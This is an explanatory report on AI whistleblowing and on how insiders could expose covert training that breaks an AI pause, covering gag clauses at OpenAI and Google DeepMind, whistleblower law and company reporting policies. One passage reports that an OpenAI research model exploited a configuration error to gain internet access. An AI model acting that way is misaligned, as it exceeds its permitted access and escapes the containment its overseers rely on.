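# Whistleblowing at AI companies and secrecy in state programs: how insiders could expose covert AI development

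## What a secret breach of an AI pause is and who could reveal it

An AI pause is an agreed or promised halt or slowdown in some kind of AI development, such as the training of models more capable than any that exist. Companies can make one, alone or together, and so can states. A breach is secretly doing what the pause forbids. AI models are developed on computers in buildings that outsiders rarely enter, so the first person to learn of a breach may well be an insider, meaning anyone whose work gives them knowledge of it, such as an employee, a contractor, an evaluator, an official or a soldier. The recipient is the person or body that receives an insider's disclosure, such as a manager, a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or a foreign government.

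Most discussion of AI whistleblowing concerns companies because they train the best-known models. But states can also run AI programs, and a pause among states would depend on people bound by secrecy laws rather than employment contracts.

### A hidden training run

Suppose a company promises not to start any training run above 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California's AI law SB 53 uses to define a "frontier developer." Some months later the company starts such a run anyway, and managers record it in internal systems as an upgrade to a customer-service product.

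A training run of 10^26 operations is hard to keep secret among a few people. A chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 2.3 million days to complete it, so finishing in three months would take roughly 25,000 such chips. Faster chips reduce that number, but people still have to reserve the machines, pay for them, supply the data and restart the run when it crashes, and each of them would see a different part of it.

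| Insider | What they would see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The model's size, its training data, its test scores | Hardly any, if they know what the company promised |
| Infrastructure staff | Thousands of chips reserved for months under a label that does not fit | A big but permitted job, or many small ones pooled together |
| Security staff | A group of machines cut off from the rest, with a short list of people allowed in | Protection against theft |
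| Finance staff | Computing costs far above the stated project's budget | Growth in customer demand |
| Contractors | One batch of data to label, or one hall of machines to repair | Almost any project |
| Cloud suppliers | A customer's rented chips running flat out for weeks | Any heavy permitted use, since the supplier sees the load and seldom the purpose |

The researchers would see through the cover name because they would recognize a new general-purpose model when training one. The infrastructure staff might also see through it before long. The others each know only part of the project, so a finance analyst and a repair technician would have to compare notes before either had much to report.

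A company can also reduce the number of people who know about its work, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of machines, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This makes it harder to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a company meant to break a pause, the same isolation would leave fewer employees able to notice.

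Outsiders can look for covert training chiefly through power use and chip purchases, but both are ambiguous. A data center draws heavy power whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a company can mix the two. Purchases leave a longer trail, but it can also mislead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. The US Commerce Department spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, and Commerce placed the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. Meanwhile, Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips through data centers abroad, so purchase records did not show who was using the chips. An insider can reveal which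 model the chips are training and for whom.

### Four steps from a breach to its exposure

For an insider to expose the hidden run, four things have to happen.

1. The insider must know about the activity.
2. The insider must recognize it as a breach.
3. The insider must be willing to speak.
4. The insider must reach a recipient who is able to check the claim and act on it.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If an employee had even odds at every step, only one employee in sixteen would complete all four. These odds are illustrative, but they show why even a good hotline does little for people who never learn what they are looking at. A large project has more people who might complete the steps, so the number of informed insiders matters as well as the leak rate, which is the chance that one informed insider reveals the secret in one year.

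An insider can see evidence of a breach without recognizing it. The infrastructure engineer in the example sees an oversized job, but to call it a breach, the engineer has to know that the company made a promise, know where the limit lies, and be fairly sure that the job crosses it. Managers can create doubt about each of these points, especially if the promise is vague. They might describe the run as a set of smaller experiments, or tell staff that the lawyers have approved an exception.

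Finding someone to tell is also difficult, because the people who can check a claim are often not the people who can act on it. A journalist can publish the claim but cannot inspect the machines. A regulator may be able to inspect them if it has the legal power and employs people who can read a training log. The insider's own manager could stop the training run immediately but may have ordered it.

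### The pauses and promises of 2026

Two leading companies paused some of their training in the autumn of 2026, and both cases show how little outsiders can see. In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models while it repaired its defences. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to statements quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nothing suggests that the company broke a promise, but its most advanced training had been running again for three weeks before it told the public, and a company with something to hide would have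 had no reason to tell anyone.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons Amodei gave were securing the weights and improving the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

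Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece hostile to Anthropic, asks how anyone outside the company would know that this pause had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see the run begin. Even this critic believes that something was moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Its products gave no clue, since it released two new models on 9 November, the month the postponed run was to have started.

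The terms of the delay would also make a breach hard to recognize. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the postponement, as UA.News notes, and the 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capabilities work. An employee who suspected cheating would first have to convince the people who wrote those definitions that the work was not exempt.

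OpenAI has made a similar complaint about its rivals. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said in a 30 November statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

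In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Over 1,000 of them signed it, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter commits no company to anything, so nobody can breach it. It is only weak evidence that insiders would reveal a secret breach of a pause, because signing alongside a thousand others is much safer than revealing an employer's secret alone, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed too, according to a company post that Fortune quoted.

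In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI company; coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries; and then coordination with states such as China. He called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, although thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing for a slower pace while repeating that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He uses "pause" to mean a full stop, but a binding limit on pace would also be a pause in the broader sense of an agreed slowdown, and a company could break it in secret.

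Who could spot a breach would depend on how lawmakers wrote such a limit. UA.News describes two options in the November essay. The law could cap the computing power that companies devote to increasing capabilities, or it could forbid them to train and deploy models past a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the capability threshold. Finance and infrastructure staff could often tell that a company had exceeded a computing cap, because they handle the amounts involved. Only the people who test the model and see the results could tell that it had passed a capability threshold, and a dishonest company could also evade the threshold by postponing the tests.

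The White House answered the calls for regulation with an accord, which Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed on 29 September. The one-page document calls for "robust internal controls" and outside auditors but sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) explains. Neither measure limits training. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. On 3 December the signatories and administration officials agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and a board committee is to review compliance by 31 January 2027.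 Insiders could usefully report to the auditors, particularly if staff may approach them directly. However, the auditors would be working for the company they audit, and the accord gives them no penalty to impose.

As of early December 2026, no binding pause seems to exist among companies or states. The evidence is mostly the lack of any public sign of one, which is weaker than a document would be, but the public record is consistent with it. In Congress, rules for the most advanced AI were still in draft at the start of the month. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Between the United States and China, the steps Amodei welcomed in November were only an incident hotline and encouragement of further cooperation. President Trump had refused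 the September call to slow down, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An insider who revealed a hidden run today would mostly be exposing a broken promise, and few recipients could do more than publish the fact.

### Dismissal on one side, prison on the other

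Insiders at companies and in state programs face different penalties for speaking. A company punishes an insider mainly through dismissal and lawsuits, based on contracts. Confidentiality agreements bar employees from revealing the employer's non-public information, and non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticizing the employer even with public facts. A company may also threaten vested equity, the share in its value that an employee has already earned. In some cases the law creates protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not punish someone for making. SB 53, for example, reserves most of its protection for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A state can imprison people as well as dismiss them. Much of the evidence in a state program would be classified information, which the government has formally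 marked secret and opens only to cleared people who need it, and revealing it can be a serious crime. Officials also practise compartmentalization, showing each person only the part of a project needed for their own task, so fewer people know enough to recognize a breach. An employee whose company is cheating can turn to the government, but an official whose government is cheating may find that the only outside body with any leverage is a foreign state, and going there can count as espionage.

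## Contracts that keep staff silent at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

An AI company cannot classify information, so it has to persuade each employee to promise silence and give them a reason to keep the promise. For several years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that reason was the employee's equity.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and at first neither gave a reason in public. Other former staff were also quiet. Piper (2024) explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke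 the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

Equity often makes up most of a startup employee's pay. OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, was also a private company, so its staff could not sell shares on a stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets employees sell some of their equity to investors.

Vox later reported, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign. OpenAI's terms gave them 60 days to sign a general release, which is a promise not to sue, or lose their equity. The agreements OpenAI sent them combined this release with the lifetime ban on criticism, and in two cases the offer expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing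 "could impact your equity". California law entitles a departing employee to at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement, so seven calendar days was about the shortest deadline OpenAI could set.

Most people signed. When one person hired a lawyer instead, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers. Shares that the owner can never sell are worth little, yet OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

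Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI approached human ability, left without signing the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal kept him free to criticize the company, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied, so he would have broken a contract by revealing a hidden training run.

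### The apology and the complaint

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized the day after the first Vox report. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity and never would, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

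The leaked papers make this hard to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The documents contained the 60-day rule and let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and decide who could take part in tender offers. Kwon's signature was on a letter that told leavers to sign or lose their units. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them, so the signatures do not prove what Altman knew. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later said in a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025) that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices.

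Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticizing the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may have left some of the best-informed former employees bound. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let critics sell shares in tender offers. In June 2024 the company said current and former staff would be able to sell on the same terms.

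Some insiders had meanwhile gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Their lawyers' press release, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
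- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements had to stay confidential even though they themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for people who report violations.

The consent requirement matters most for a pause on AI development, because an employee who wanted to report a hidden training run to the government would have needed permission from the company hiding it.

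The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI and make it tell past and present staff about their right to report. The agency does not seem to have announced any charge, fine or settlement over the agreements. It rarely comments on investigations, so its silence does not show whether it opened one. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) also wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024, asking whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. An answer to the second question would show how often the consent rule stopped a report, but none seems to be public.

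Anthropic used similar terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the clauses since June, and that it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also acknowledged that some agreements had been unclear about whether people who signed them could say so. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity. This is a large difference from OpenAI, because departing employees could refuse Anthropic's terms and lose only their severance pay.

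### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

More than two years later, staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discovered a similar clause in their British contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch said the clause had no exemption for protected disclosures, and that he had formally raised the problem inside the company in September without result, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

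Current employees then checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where a few posted an emoji reading "1984". Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Washington Post's reporting, says that the contract the newspaper reviewed set no end date for the obligation.

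Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires and removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Existing contracts did not change, and the employees who protested want Google to delete the clause from those as well, because it could later decide to enforce it. New hires may criticize Google after they leave but not while they work there, which is when an insider is most likely to know of a breach.

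Some coverage, such as The A.V. Club's *Google DeepMind researchers want out of NDA to discuss AI risks*, calls the clause a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). That term usually means a confidentiality agreement, and Google did not mention relaxing those in either of its statements. A former DeepMind engineer who relied on those statements could therefore call the company reckless but could not safely describe an unannounced model.

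### A private substitute for secrecy law

Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements deter a company's staff from speaking roughly as criminal law deters government staff, and the threat of losing equity can take the place of the threat of prison. Equity works well for this because the company already controls it. A company with only a contract must find out who spoke, sue them, and convince a court that they broke the agreement and caused a loss. If the company can cancel equity or block its sale, it can do so without suing, and the former employee then has to sue to get it back.

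| | Classified information in the US | OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024 | DeepMind's older British contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Loss of clearance and job; prison, under laws such as the Espionage Act | Loss of vested equity, or of the chance to sell it | A lawsuit for damages or a court order to stop |
| Enforcer | Public prosecutors and courts | The company, without needing a court | Google, through the courts |
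| Duration | Until the information is declassified, which for many old records happens automatically after 25 years | Life | No end date, though Google says it will not enforce the clause after departure |
| Exceptions | Reports to certain cleared officials | None for regulators without company consent, according to the SEC complaint | None written in, according to Kirsch, though British law adds some |
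| Secrecy about the rule | The laws are public, though the existence of some programs is secret | The agreement itself was secret | None reported |

The contracts carried much weaker penalties than secrecy law, since nobody goes to prison for criticizing an employer. But OpenAI's terms were stricter than classification in that they covered criticism based on public information, which secrecy law generally leaves alone, and were themselves secret. An American official can read the statute that punishes leaks and discuss it with colleagues, whereas an OpenAI employee could not legally warn the next departing colleague what the exit papers would contain. This helps explain how the terms survived for about five years before a journalist saw them.

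### What an employee stands to lose

Suppose an infrastructure engineer has left a private AI company and wants to tell a journalist about the hidden training run. The engineer has $2 million in vested equity and $350,000 in other savings, roughly the proportions Kokotajlo described. A legal fight would cost $300,000. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate which terms matter.

| Situation | Chance of losing the equity | Chance of a legal fight | Expected loss |
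|---|---|---|---|
| Company threatens vested equity | 50% | 50% | $1,150,000 |
| Company has withdrawn the threat, confidentiality agreement remains | 5% | 20% | $160,000 |
| No equity, confidentiality agreement remains | 0% | 20% | $60,000 |

OpenAI's change in 2024 mattered, even though the confidentiality agreements stayed, because withdrawing the threat to equity removes most of the expected loss. If the company did take the equity, suing might look worthwhile, since a 70% chance of winning would return $1.4 million on average for $300,000 in costs. But the engineer would have to spend almost all of the family's remaining savings before learning the result.

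The average loss also understates how bad a small risk is when someone could lose most of what they own. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to a person. On that assumption, a 5% chance of losing the $2 million would be as bad for this engineer as losing about $213,000 for certain, more than twice the average loss of $100,000.

Equity can discourage a disclosure even without a contractual threat, because proof that a company had secretly broken a pause would probably lower the value of the insider's own shares. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded a company, as saying that his locked-up vested equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had threatened him. Jacob Coxon had less to lose when he resigned from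 Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. He had worked there for four months, and staff must stay six months before their stock vests, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he still owned equity in OpenAI, his former employer. Employees with no equity at stake are often the newest, and they usually know less about what a company is doing than longer-serving staff.

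### Where the law overrides the contract

Several laws cancel parts of these contracts, but each covers only disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients, and violations of a pause on AI development may not be among those subjects.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive their whistleblower rewards. A fine of that size would matter little to a large AI developer. The rule also covers only securities violations, so it would apply to reports about a hidden training run only if the run involved misleading investors. For example, if a listed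 company had told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying a training run, but had secretly started it anyway, an employee would have a good reason to go to the SEC.

The US National Labor Relations Act protects employees' right to act together over their pay and conditions. In McLaren Macomb, a 2023 case about a Michigan hospital, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The ruling does not protect most managers and supervisors, who might be the first to learn of a hidden training run. It also concerns working conditions, which may not cover the development of a secret model. The board held the opposite position as recently as 2020, so the ruling may not last.

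**Trade-secret immunity.** A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court, but it gives immunity to people, including contractors and consultants, who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that fails to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the act.

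The wording leaves two gaps. The immunity applies to liability under trade-secret law, so a company could still try to sue for breach of contract. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, and training a model after publicly promising not to is usually legal, unless the promise misled investors or customers. Under the promises of 2026, the engineer who gave the training logs to a federal official might therefore have no immunity. A statute that made the pause a legal duty would close this second gap, even if it didn't mention whistleblowers.

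In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that purports to prevent a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of a list of wrongs, such as a crime, a failure to meet a legal obligation, or a danger to health and safety. British tribunals have counted contractual duties as legal obligations, so if companies signed a binding contract to pause, an employee in London could report a violation on that ground. If the companies had only made a public promise, the employee would have to argue that breaking it endangered health or safety.

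Section 43J does not affect the rest of the clause. Liguori's objection to military contracts is mostly an opinion about a lawful business decision, and an opinion is not a protected disclosure. Protection also depends on the recipient. A disclosure to the employer or an official regulator is fairly easily protected, but a worker who goes to a journalist has to meet stricter tests. Usually they must have tried other routes first or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

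### Why an unenforceable clause still silences people

One DeepMind employee doubted that a court would uphold the lifetime ban and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports this remark and another worker's view that the public often learns about AI's harms only when insiders speak out. The clause may equally have been old boilerplate that no lawyer bothered to remove, but its effect on staff would be much the same.

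Employees read their contracts but not the case law, so a void clause can still keep them silent. To learn that a clause is void, an employee has to suspect it, find a lawyer, and pay for an opinion that might be wrong. In England, the losing side usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, so even a weak claim by a company of Google's size is frightening. The employer generally faces no penalty for leaving a void clause in a contract.

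Research on noncompete agreements, which forbid people to join a rival, provides good evidence of this effect. Some American states refuse to enforce these agreements. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of 11,505 American workers and found that those with noncompetes changed employers less often even in states where the clauses had no legal force. Their decisions depended on whether they believed the employer would sue. The comparison is imperfect because accusing an employer is more public than changing jobs, but an accusation also seems more likely to provoke a lawsuit, so the fear of being sued should be at least as strong.

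The law also cannot stop every kind of retaliation. Liguori told the BBC that people feared for their careers, and a void clause can add to that fear by making criticism look like misconduct. Still, Liguori and Kirsch both spoke out while the old wording was in place, and there is no report of Google suing either. But both had already resigned, and the two employees who criticized the clause while still at the company spoke to the Washington Post only anonymously.

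### What the companies can fairly protect

AI companies have secrets worth keeping. A rival or foreign government that stole a model's weights would get the result of a huge training run just by copying some files. Training methods are even harder to guard, since a researcher can carry them to a new job in memory. Trade-secret law also pushes companies toward confidentiality agreements, because a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to protect its information can't claim it as a trade secret. Secrecy would matter even more during a pause, since a leaked method could help a developer who hadn't agreed to stop.

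Employees can also be wrong. Spider's Web notes that a worker who criticizes their company is not necessarily impartial, and may misread the risk, lack the wider context or dislike a lawful decision. A false accusation of cheating could seriously damage a pause, because rivals might use it as an excuse to resume training.

These are good arguments for confidentiality agreements. They do little to justify a lifetime ban on criticism, which also covers remarks that reveal no secret, or a ban on mentioning the agreement itself. The engineer who knows about the hidden run could write a useful report without revealing the weights or the training method. The report would give the dates of the run, the number of chips, the false project name and the promise that the run violates. A company could reasonably object to a newspaper publishing its chip numbers, because competitors would read them. It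 has a much weaker objection to a confidential report to a regulator that can inspect the machines and keep the details private.

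## The Right to Warn letter and the companies' reporting policies

On 4 June 2024, eighteen days after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit papers, thirteen insiders published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to go well beyond removing a clause and let staff take serious concerns to the public when nobody inside the company would act. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

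### Risks that break no law

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company that might be causing the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

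*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example in which a company's own tests show that its new model can be talked into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge to bring after a disaster, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. An employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might therefore have no legal remedy. The same is true of an engineer who reports a hidden training run, as long as the pause is only a promise and not a legal requirement.

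### The four commitments

The signatories asked companies to promise four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organization that has relevant expertise.
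3. To support open criticism, and to let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those recipients, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Only the fourth commitment would let employees publish confidential information. Once a company has an adequate process for reporting concerns anonymously to its board, regulators and an independent organization, employees should use that process first and go public only if it fails. Until then, they remain free to go straight to the public. In both cases they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company that made this commitment would have a good reason to build such a process, because employees would then be expected to use it before going public.

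The signatories did not define an "adequate" process, say when one has failed, or set a deadline. The European Union's whistleblowing directive gives the bodies that receive reports three months to provide substantive feedback, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). The hidden run in the example would take about as long, so if the engineer had to wait three months before going public, the company could finish training the model first, despite a pause.

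### What the companies have published

Much of what outsiders know about the companies' reporting rules comes from two nonprofits. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders, began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 former AI company employees, legal experts and academics signed up to it. In *AI Companies*, AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, so publishing them would not harm the companies, and that many employees do not know or trust their own company's rules. One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the policies, and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies about their policies and published their answers in *Whistleblowing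 policies* (2025).

OpenAI was the first to publish a policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report to a manager, the legal or human resources departments, or the Compliance team, which also runs an anonymous channel called the Integrity Line. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous user. Staff may also report to regulators, police or Congress without telling the company. The policy forbids retaliation but lists media leaks as misconduct. It mentions a right to speak publicly only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances.

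Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy covering only violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports go through an outside supplier's system to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Anthropic still kept its rules on other misconduct private but, unlike the other companies, publicly promised to monitor how its reporting system performs.

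Google publishes a code of conduct but keeps its detailed whistleblowing policies private. It told the Future of Life Institute that its contracts restrict only public statements and explicitly allow staff to report internally or to regulators. This is hard to reconcile with the British contract clause that Andreas Kirsch posted a year later, which he said had no exemption for protected disclosures. Google may have been describing only its American contracts.

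xAI, which makes the Grok models, has a private policy that covers only violations of law. Meta is missing from the survey. Neither company, nor Google DeepMind, had published a whistleblowing policy by 27 January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

| Company | Published policy | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Retaliation | Right to speak publicly |
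|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Managers, Compliance, Legal, human resources | Yes, with technical protection | Forbidden | Only where EU law grants it |
| Anthropic | Violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy only | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Yes, through an outside supplier | Forbidden | Yes, by its own survey answer |
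| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Not public in detail | Yes, with technical protection, by its own survey answer | Penalties for those who retaliate, by its own survey answer | Yes, by its own survey answer |
| xAI | None as of January 2026 | Managers, Legal, human resources | Yes, but no stated technical protection | No specific act forbidden | No, only reports to authorities |
| Meta | None as of January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

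None of the five companies seems to have adopted all four commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have partly met the first by dropping some non-disparagement clauses or promising not to enforce them. Three companies say they have an anonymous channel with technical protection, as the second commitment requires, but none describes a single channel that also reaches regulators and an independent organization.

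The embedded evaluators who arrived in late 2026 might partly fill the role of the independent organization. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, except for categories such as model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An engineer could presumably tell METR that a secret run existed without describing the model's design. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, including Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. OpenAI staff may still hesitate to talk, because that autumn the company dismissed three safety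 researchers over disputed allegations that they mishandled sensitive information.

On the fourth commitment, the companies' survey answers look better than their policies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all chose the survey option that their policies broadly protect staff who turn to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. That would be close to what the signatories wanted. But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, and its published policy gives American employees no right to speak to a journalist. Anthropic's and Google's answers are also weak evidence without the text of their policies.

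### If senior management ordered the run

If the engineer reports the hidden training run through OpenAI's Integrity Line and the chief executive ordered the run, the Compliance team would first have to choose between two procedures.

If Compliance treated the report as an AI safety concern, it would consult experts on whether "the right decision makers" had made the decision with enough information. The chief executive is plainly a right decision maker and would know all about the run. Compliance could therefore conclude that this was a business decision made with appropriate involvement, and close the case without asking whether the company had broken its promise. It could also pass the concern to senior leadership, which already knew, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which might not. The engineer cannot insist that the concern go to the committee. AIWI found no appeal process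 and no separate route for reports about senior leaders.

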